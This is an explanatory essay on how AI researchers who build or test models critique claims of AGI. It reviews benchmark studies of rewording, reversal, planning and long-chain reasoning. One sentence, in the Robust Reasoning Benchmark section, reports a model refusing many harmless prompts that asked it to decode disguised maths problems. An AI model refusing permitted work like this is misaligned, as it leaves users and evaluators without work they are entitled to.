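# Insider critiques of AI capabilities and what they show about claims of artificial general intelligence

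## Who the inside critics are and which claims about AGI they dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a chess engine or a spam filter, which does one job. The term dates from 1997, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use around 2002. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls being advised in 1990, just after finishing her doctorate, to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

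In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Other prominent researchers think AGI is still a few years away. Much of the best-documented doubt about both positions comes from people who build, train or test these systems for a living. The value of their findings depends on how the systems work and on which claim each finding addresses.

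### How a current system is made and measured

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The first stage of training consists entirely of having the model predict each next token in trillions of tokens of writing and adjusting the weights to reduce the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

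Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that learning to guess the next word can produce general ability because doing it well takes a good deal of knowledge of the world as well as grammar. In people, language is a separate faculty, and patients who lose their words to brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation in language models, so he thinks mastering language makes every other ability possible for them. A large part of the dispute is whether mastering language leads that far.

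After this first stage, a model can reliably do little except continue text. Laboratories therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. To make a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, they add reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This works best where answers can be checked automatically, which is probably one reason progress has been so quick in mathematics and programming. Engineers then freeze the weights, so the model learns nothing lasting in ordinary use. When it seems to remember an earlier conversation, other software has put text from that conversation back into its input.

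That other software is the harness. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists its usual parts as prompt assembly, tool access, memory management and error recovery. The harness gives the model a task, then repeatedly carries out the action specified in the model's output (such as searching the web or running code), returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. The choice of harness can greatly affect a score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society.

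ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Strictly, a benchmark measures only how often a given model in a given harness succeeds at those tasks. Any broader conclusion is an inference, and such inferences often fail. By 2021 the best programs outscored people, mostly paid online workers, on several well-known tests of reading and question answering, and headlines announced that computers read better than humans. Mitchell explains, however, that programs could succeed on many of these tests by using shortcuts, statistical patterns in the questions that lead to the right answer without the skill being tested. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can also make the inference unreliable.

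### The people who count as inside critics

Criticism of this sort is fifty years old. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, attacked colleagues who called the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and then assumed that the program understood something. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics". In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. He also mocked researchers who treat a list of the faults in version one as if it were version two. Ireson-Paine's later summary, which has the same title, notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes himself. McDermott ends the paper by calling most AI workers responsible people and supposing that other fields would look as bad on inspection.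 Mitchell applies his point to benchmarks, arguing that to name a test General Language Understanding Evaluation is to assume what a high score on it ought to establish.

McDermott is an inside critic, meaning someone who builds or trains AI systems, or whose research is testing them, and who publishes evidence or arguments about their limits. Inside critics today hold quite different positions, and a critic's position affects both what they can see and what they stand to gain.

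Some inside critics have built language models at the leading laboratories. Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led AI work at the carmaker Tesla, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist for years. They know from practice what each stage of training does and where it falls short. But much of their evidence stays inside companies, so readers get an experienced judgement without data they can check. Such critics' doubts often go against their own interests, though less so when the critic has founded a new laboratory, as Sutskever has, and needs to explain why existing methods are not enough.

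Critics who are building rival approaches have a more obvious stake. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants systems that acquire a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including after its own actions. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn from their own experience and rely much less on human writing. Both may be right about what language models lack, but only a working system could show that their own designs supply it.

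Some of the insiders design tests of AI capabilities. François Chollet devised the ARC series, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. METR's estimate for one leading model of December 2025 lay above the exponential trend, and people who expect AGI soon often cite such figures, so METR is not a body of sceptics. Chollet is more partisan. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints an older remark in which he says that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" and complains that the industry has overindulged in language models.

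Other critics are academics who test models, such as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who works on planning. Their great advantage is that other researchers can usually obtain their questions and prompts and repeat the tests. But they work slowly by industry standards, and a laboratory may have replaced the model by the time the paper comes out.

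The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most famous critic of early AI, was an outsider. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965), he drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to argue that human skill rests on an informal grasp of situations that no set of rules can capture. He didn't build programs or run experiments on them, and insiders held this against him. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus "classifies as impossible programs a beginner could write". Papert also arranged a chess match in which Dreyfus lost to a program.

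Dreyfus nonetheless came out of the larger argument rather well. The forecasts he had ridiculed, including a computer chess champion by 1967, did not come true on time, and by the early 1990s several of his opinions had become mainstream. Inside and outside critics therefore differ in the kind of evidence they offer, not in whether they turn out to be right. An argument from phenomenology, like his, gives a reader no test to repeat. Insiders can still use outsiders' arguments. Mitchell takes from Dreyfus the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that every success, however narrow, is a step along a continuum that ends in general intelligence.

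Gary Marcus is harder to classify. He trained as a psychologist, made his name studying how children learn language, and founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. He reports failures he has found in current systems, but most of his influence comes from commenting on other people's results. It seems reasonable to count him as an inside critic when he reports his own tests and as a commentator otherwise.

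### Arrival, nearness and sufficiency

Arguments about AGI often combine three claims that require different evidence. The arrival claim is that AGI already exists. The nearness claim is that it will exist within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leaders of frontier laboratories say one to four years. The sufficiency claim is that present methods, given more computing power and data, are enough to reach AGI.

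If AGI already exists by some definition, then present methods are enough to produce AGI by that definition. But whether present methods are enough doesn't settle when AGI will arrive. They might be enough in principle but need so much computing power that AGI is decades away. Or they might fall short, and AGI might still come soon because somebody finds what is missing.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is near but has not arrived. According to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he would call a machine AGI only if it had every cognitive ability that people have. In April 2026 he named several things that AI still could not do, including continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from experience after the main training has ended. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in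 Tom's Guide, also lists memory and consistent reasoning. People learn from experience and the models do not, so the lack of continual learning is enough to rule out current AI as AGI by his definition. Yet by October he had shortened his forecast from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. These views are consistent because he expects researchers to close the gap. To challenge the claim that AGI is near, a critic has to show that closing the gap will take a long time, which is harder than showing that it exists. The gap also leaves open whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, since more of the same training might close it, or only a new method might.

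One difficulty with the sufficiency claim is that "present methods" keep changing. When Mitchell wrote in 2021, researchers were debating whether more network layers and more training data would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. Since then, laboratories have added reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning and harnesses that let models use tools. A critic who said in 2021 that next-word training would never be enough can call these additions a concession, while a defender can answer that the systems are still built around a language model. Both readings seem fair, so a sufficiency claim means little without a date and some account of which methods it includes.

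### What different definitions of AGI require

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions of AGI. Language models did most of the drafting, under human review. One of the definitions, from OpenAI's charter, requires systems to perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. It usefully refers to something measurable, but leaves open which tasks qualify, how much is "most", and whether driving a lorry or nursing a patient counts.

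Another way to define AGI is to list the cognitive abilities of an educated adult, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and check whether a system has each one. Some versions turn the result into a score. Jagged ability, meaning strong performance on some tasks and failure on others that people find similar or easier, counts against a system much more under this kind of definition. A system without long-term memory might still do a great deal of paid work because its harness stores notes for it, but the checklist would still record it as lacking memory.

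Chollet's approach differs from both in equating intelligence with efficiency at learning new skills. By that standard, an impressive list of accomplishments proves little, since it may be the result of enormous amounts of training. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, similarly complains to Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, but would have read far less than people have and would reason better.

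Disputes over AGI also depend on whether "general" means broad or skilled. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig emphasized breadth, and on that basis announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. People who also require human-level skill were bound to disagree, and no experiment could have settled a disagreement about the definition. Forecasts can likewise seem to conflict when they are about different things. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist is predicting when it will spread through the economy.

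### When a finding counts against a claim

Suppose, then, that an inside critic reports a failure. Four questions decide whether it tells against a claim about AGI.

An AI system can fail a test because the answer key is wrong or because the testing software cut its answer short. If the system is compared with people, they may have had clearer instructions. Successes deserve the same suspicion, because a system can pass by using shortcuts or because the test material was in its training data.

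A critic's result may no longer hold for present systems. In 2024 people made fun of ChatGPT because it could not count the letter r in "strawberry". Newer models can, so a critic who still relied on that example would be out of date. Outdated evidence is especially weak against the claim that AGI has arrived, because that claim is always about the best system of the day. An old failure can still matter if each new generation of models fails in the same way on harder tasks.

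Two failures may look equally silly in a demonstration but differ in how easily they can be fixed. The strawberry mistake came largely from the way text enters a model, in tokens that hide the individual letters, and a model can get round it by spelling the word out first. Models don't learn lastingly because developers freeze their weights, and it is much less obvious how to change that practice without damaging what the model already knows. Whether the cause of a failure will last is usually the most important question for the nearness and sufficiency claims, but critics tend to offer the least evidence on it, because a test of behaviour seldom reveals the cause of the behaviour.

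Finally, how much a missing ability counts against a claim of AGI depends on whether the claimant's definition requires it. When Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot came close to an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes readers who objected that the teenager has 17 years of earlier training and that self-driving cars already carry passengers. If LeCun's facts are right, they count heavily against a claim of AGI under any definition that includes physical work. If the definition covers only cognitive tasks, they are indirect evidence that the machine understands the world less well than its mathematics suggests, and a critic would have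 to show that weakness in cognitive tasks as well.

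## Tests that reword familiar problems

A benchmark score alone doesn't show whether a model remembered the answers or worked them out. Testers can address this by changing a problem while keeping its logic. They swap the names, change the numbers, reorder the sentences or add an irrelevant detail, then check whether accuracy falls. Many such tests start from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. The table gives an invented problem in that style with two altered versions.

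| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 22 |
| New names and numbers | Tomas fires 7 batches of 14 bowls and sells 59 bowls. How many bowls are left? | 39 |
| Irrelevant detail | Maya bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50 rolls. Four of the rolls were slightly darker than the others. How many rolls are left? | 22 |

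Anyone who understands the original should be able to solve the other two. A model that solves the original but fails the version with bowls may have been trained on the original, or may match problems to solutions by how they look. A model that answers 18 to the last version has subtracted the four darker rolls, perhaps because nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer.

A fall in accuracy can also have more ordinary causes. The new numbers may be harder to calculate with, and an added detail that was meant to be irrelevant may be ambiguous or change the answer. If the test has only a hundred questions, chance can move a score by several points. People also make mistakes when the numbers change, so a tester who hasn't tried the questions on people doesn't know how much a competent solver's accuracy would vary.

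### Apple's GSM-Symbolic test

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Apple. The team turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them. They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a set called GSM-NoOp, in which each question contains a statement that sounds relevant but isn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, the last two of which were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

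| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o but lowered Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy by about eight points. The irrelevant statements lowered every model's accuracy, though o1-preview's fell about half as much as GPT-4o's. One question about a shopper buying school supplies included the statement that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the bill, although the task was to work out what the shopper should pay now. Giving a model eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question generally failed to restore the lost accuracy,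 though a few weaker models improved a good deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

Lower scores on versions with extra conditions are poor evidence that a model doesn't understand the problem, because those versions are harder. A phone bill with three price bands and a discount takes more steps to calculate than one with two price bands. If a solver gets each step right with probability q, it gets n steps right with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.95, it completes three steps correctly 86% of the time and six steps 74% of the time, even though it understands the problem equally well in both cases.

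### Whether the smaller falls are real

The drops of a few points drew objections within weeks. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov pointed out that chance would produce the reported variation in a model's score between sets of 100 questions, which sometimes exceeded 12 points. If a model has probability p of answering each of N questions correctly, the variance of its number of correct answers is Np(1 − p). For 100 questions and p = 0.8, the standard deviation is 4, while Apple's team reported a variation of about 3 for Gemma2-9b-it.

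Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers tended to be bigger. In the only template the Apple paper printed in full, the original question involves 62 toys, but the template picks a total between 100 and 500. Ivanova's team measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in addition and estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower its score on that template by 4.5 points. Its score actually fell 5.9 points across the whole test. The same method gave an estimate of only 0.8 points for a Llama model, and one template is a small sample. Arithmetic errors are a plausible cause of the lower scores, but this analysis doesn't show how much of the drop they explain.

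In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under these critics' assumptions. They say that extensive statistical testing would not add much to the paper's main purpose. That seems a weak answer where scores fell by a few points.

In a fuller check, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the open models and fitted the equation log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bV + u to each. In this equation, p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for a reworded question and 0 for an original, and u allows for some templates being harder than others. A negative b means the model did worse on the reworded questions. They found a statistically significant change in only 8 models, and 4 of those changes lost significance once they allowed for the size of the numbers. One model,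 phi-2, did no worse on the reworded questions when it could write a short program to do the sums. Only two models showed a change for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

However, a result that falls short of significance doesn't rule out a real fall. A score on 100 original questions is uncertain by three or four points, so a test this small can easily miss a fall of five. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), which covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, reports that some small models Apple's team did not test also score lower on the reworded questions. Its training method, which concentrates on the logical relations in a problem, raised the Llama model's score on those questions from 52.9% to 79.6%. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) repeats the view that such falls suggest memorisation. Memorisation may explain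 the falls in some models, but the re-analysis makes it hard to defend as a general explanation.

### When a detail is irrelevant

GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% when irrelevant statements were added is far too large to be chance, and the numbers in the questions hardly explain it. The more serious doubt is whether the statements were irrelevant. Someone who reads that five of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average may reasonably wonder why the questioner mentioned it.

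Apple never released these questions, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to recreate them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 945 usable questions, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant. It approved only 117. Some of the rejected clauses plainly mattered, such as a remark that officials had later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy much as the 2024 models had. On the 117 approved questions, they lost between 0 and 2 points, which could not be distinguished from no loss.

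The post's data don't quite support its conclusion that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also stopped failing once the doubtful clauses were removed, while the newer Opus 4.6 still scored lower on the unfiltered set. So the improvement came from changing the questions and is little evidence of progress in the models. The method is also circular, because a language model decided which clauses were clearly irrelevant and may have kept the ones that language models easily ignore. When Opus judged the clauses instead, it accepted 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, though the drops in score still disappeared. Asking people to judge the clauses and then answer the questions would provide better evidence than either audit.

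A separate test on the same 100 problems, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), had a similar result. It applied seven families of change at increasing strength, and only one of its models, the small GPT-4o-mini, collapsed when given distracting context. An earlier study that reordered the premises of GSM8K problems found performance drops of over 30%. The newer results suggest that distraction, at least, is now mainly a problem for weaker models.

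### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from how language models learn instead of from a benchmark. Because training pushes a model towards likely text, they expected models to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

To decode a shift cipher, the solver moves every letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. The procedure is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. The familiarity of the task mattered too. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12.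 GPT-4 decoded one sentence, about something not planned from the beginning, perfectly with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Bayes' rule offers one explanation. The probability of an answer given the cipher text is proportional to the probability of the cipher text given the answer, multiplied by the probability of the answer itself. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer but one, so the second factor can't affect the output. If the decoding is unreliable, the second factor makes the output more likely to be an ordinary sentence.

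This design avoids the main problem with GSM-Symbolic, because a shift of 12 is hardly more work than a shift of 13. But McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes, tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and left the later stages of training out of their analysis. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues more generally that the goal of the first training stage does not determine what the finished system can do. Further training changes the weights, and a harness can supply tools. A model that can write and run a ten-line decoding program should decode unlikely sentences as well as likely ones. Lin's point limits how far anyone can generalise from the cipher results, but the results still hold for the models tested.

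The closest 2026 test is *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026). They took problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, and disguised the text in 13 ways, such as spelling each word backwards or writing the text in a zigzag. The prompt explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which lowered its score but doesn't show that it couldn't solve the problems. Five openly available models did worse, with average drops in score of up to 54% and complete failure on some disguises. Answer length may explain part of the drop, because Golikov and colleagues counted any answer over 32,000 tokens as wrong.

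These disguises make the question unfamiliar, whereas McCoy's team varied how likely the answer was. The test therefore shows that the leading models of early 2026 can usually work through strange text, but it doesn't show whether they are still biased towards likely answers.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model trained on a fact stated in one order could recall it in the other. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, as in this example, the model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it almost never did, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.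 Larger models, more paraphrases and extra examples of facts stated in both orders did not help.

"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap in ordinary knowledge. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is more tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on, and the reverse questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction.

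The failure lies in how the model stores what it learns rather than in its reasoning, since GPT-4 readily infers "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B". The training method also makes a large difference. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a Llama model scored 0% on a reversal task, while GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in a text, scored about 80%.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, all at Meta, argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the reversal problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because a few facts appear everywhere and most appear rarely, often in only one order. They propose training on each text twice, once forwards and once in reverse order with names kept whole. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. All these results come from models of 2023 and early 2024, so they don't show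 how strong the effect is in current models.

### What a surviving effect would show

A drop in score caused by rewording would not by itself distinguish a model from a person. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they cited no test of schoolchildren. People also recall many things, such as the alphabet, more easily in one direction. A fair comparison would give people and models the same altered questions and the same chance to write out their working, then compare how much their scores fell.

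Even if models lost more accuracy on altered problems, this would weaken the sufficiency claim only if the gap persisted as training increased. The effect of new names and numbers doesn't seem to persist, since it was already negligible in GPT-4o. However, school arithmetic is now a poor test of this, because a model that makes almost no mistakes on the original questions may be relying on familiar patterns that the altered ones still fit. Harder problems, with original and altered versions matched in difficulty, would be more informative.

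The reversal curse may be stronger evidence, because it follows from the way the models learn and more text of the same kind may not remove it. If it persists in current models, it would count against the claim that more data and computing power alone are enough. It would count much less against the broader claim that they are enough when developers can also change the order of the training text or give the model a search tool.

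## Reasoning and planning that fail as problems get longer

At a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and each token is added to the input for the next. LeCun argued that if every token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. This matters for the sufficiency claim because much human work takes hundreds or thousands of steps that depend on one another.

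In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use LeCun's formula to calculate how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without error is pⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). A model that gets 99% of steps right can go about 69 steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to 50%, while one that gets 99.9% right can go about 693. For an 80% chance of a perfect run, the limits fall to about 22 and 223 steps. The difference between the two models would barely show on a benchmark of one-step questions, yet the better one can do tasks about ten times as long. LeCun's formula is therefore also a reason to expect large gains from small improvements in accuracy per step.

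### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that get corrected

The formula assumes that steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the answer, but neither is true in general. A model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so an early mistake can change the chance of a later one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that LeCun's estimate is loose in that case, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text.

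Error rates can also rise from one step to the next. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models failed to predict the last digit of an answer when they had to write out the whole number, but did better when the preceding digits in their input were correct. Wrong digits may make further wrong digits more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of this effect. The error rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate at the first step and c measures how much earlier errors raise later ones. With c = 0.05, an error rate of 0.1% at the first step grows to about 1.1% at the fiftieth. The equation is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't fit it to data.

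Whether a model can recover from its mistakes matters more. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a model on the wrong track gets back with probability c. The chance of being on the right track after many steps then settles at c/(c + ε) instead of falling to zero. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.05, it settles at 83%. With c = 0.0001, it settles at 1%. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of this form and assumes that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate result seldom leads to the right answer by luck. That assumption seems reasonable for a model that never checks its work, but much less so for one that does.

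An outside checker also lets a model handle longer problems. If a program catches nine out of ten mistakes and makes the model repeat those steps, an error rate of 1% falls to roughly 0.1%, and the model's limit rises from 69 steps to nearly 700. The compounding argument therefore applies most strongly to models that write their answers straight through with no checks, as most did when LeCun made the argument.

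### Multiplication, logic puzzles and lists

Dziri's team tested the idea on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on finding the largest sum from a list without using two neighbouring numbers. For the list 3, 5, 4, the answer is 3 and 4. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to near zero as the problems grew.

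Too little training might have explained the failures, so the team trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, and training it on worked solutions gave the same result. Continuing long after its scores had stopped improving didn't help either, and cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for worked solutions.

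Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of problems to pieces they had seen before. Partial calculations from the training data appeared much more often in problems the model got right. The model had not practised multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, and when it got these problems right, its written steps contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time. This is quite good evidence that the written steps did not produce those answers. But GPT-3 was the largest model they could afford to train, and they did not use reinforcement learning, so their general claim about what this kind of model can learn goes well beyond that experiment.

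### Planning with disguised names

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Kambhampati's group has tested language models on it since 2022. Valmeekam (2022) complained in *PlanBench* that most existing tests used everyday tasks, where a model might recall a plan from its training data. PlanBench instead uses formal problems of the sort that planning researchers set for their own programs. In the best known, Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld disguises the names of the actions and relations but keeps the logic the same, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

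Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of 600 small Blocksworld problems, but none solved even 5% when the names in the problems were disguised. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the names back raised its score only to 10%. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the group replaced the names with random strings, in case the older disguise had leaked into the training data, o1-preview solved 37.3%.

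Longer problems remained difficult for o1-preview, which solved only 23.63% of 110 larger problems with undisguised names, each needing at least 20 steps. It recognised only 27% of impossible problems as impossible, and for 54% of them it produced a complete plan that could not work. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on the plain version and cost $42 per hundred problems. Valmeekam and colleagues ran these tests within a week of the model's release and suspected that OpenAI had capped the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered its scores. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller study, again found success on plain problems and decline on disguised ones in a second domain, logistics.

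The best retest so far largely refutes the claim that language models can't plan. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, far harder than PlanBench's. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved when they used plain names and when random strings replaced those names.

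| System | Plain names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

When names were disguised, DeepSeek-R1 lost two-fifths of its successes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only about 6%. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, including Blocksworld, from their structure, so memory may have helped it with those. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it lost only seven of the 141 problems it had solved with plain names. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only match familiar words.

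Gemini was still well behind on some kinds of problem, such as routing a team of rovers, where it solved 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues asked for any valid plan, not the shortest, and they expect conventional planners to keep a decisive advantage when the shortest plan is required. The old criticism that language models need too much computing power also still applies, since the planners ran on a single processor core while the models needed clusters of specialised chips. Not all recent models have caught up, either. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of a set of PlanBench problems unaided, but GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than within a system built around formal planning, where it scored perfectly on three of the four kinds of problem.

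### Apple's four puzzles

The most widely argued-over test of long problems came from the Apple group behind GSM-Symbolic. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could turn up without changing the rules, and they chose four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
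- In checker jumping, red and blue counters in a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a counter of the other colour.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The main comparison paired similar models, one of which wrote out its reasoning before answering. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, most with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

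On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds of model solved almost none of the hard ones. The reasoning models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. This decline was clearest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on what extra reasoning can achieve.

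In another experiment, they put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Its accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They got the same result with checker jumping, a puzzle whose solution method models were less likely to have memorised.

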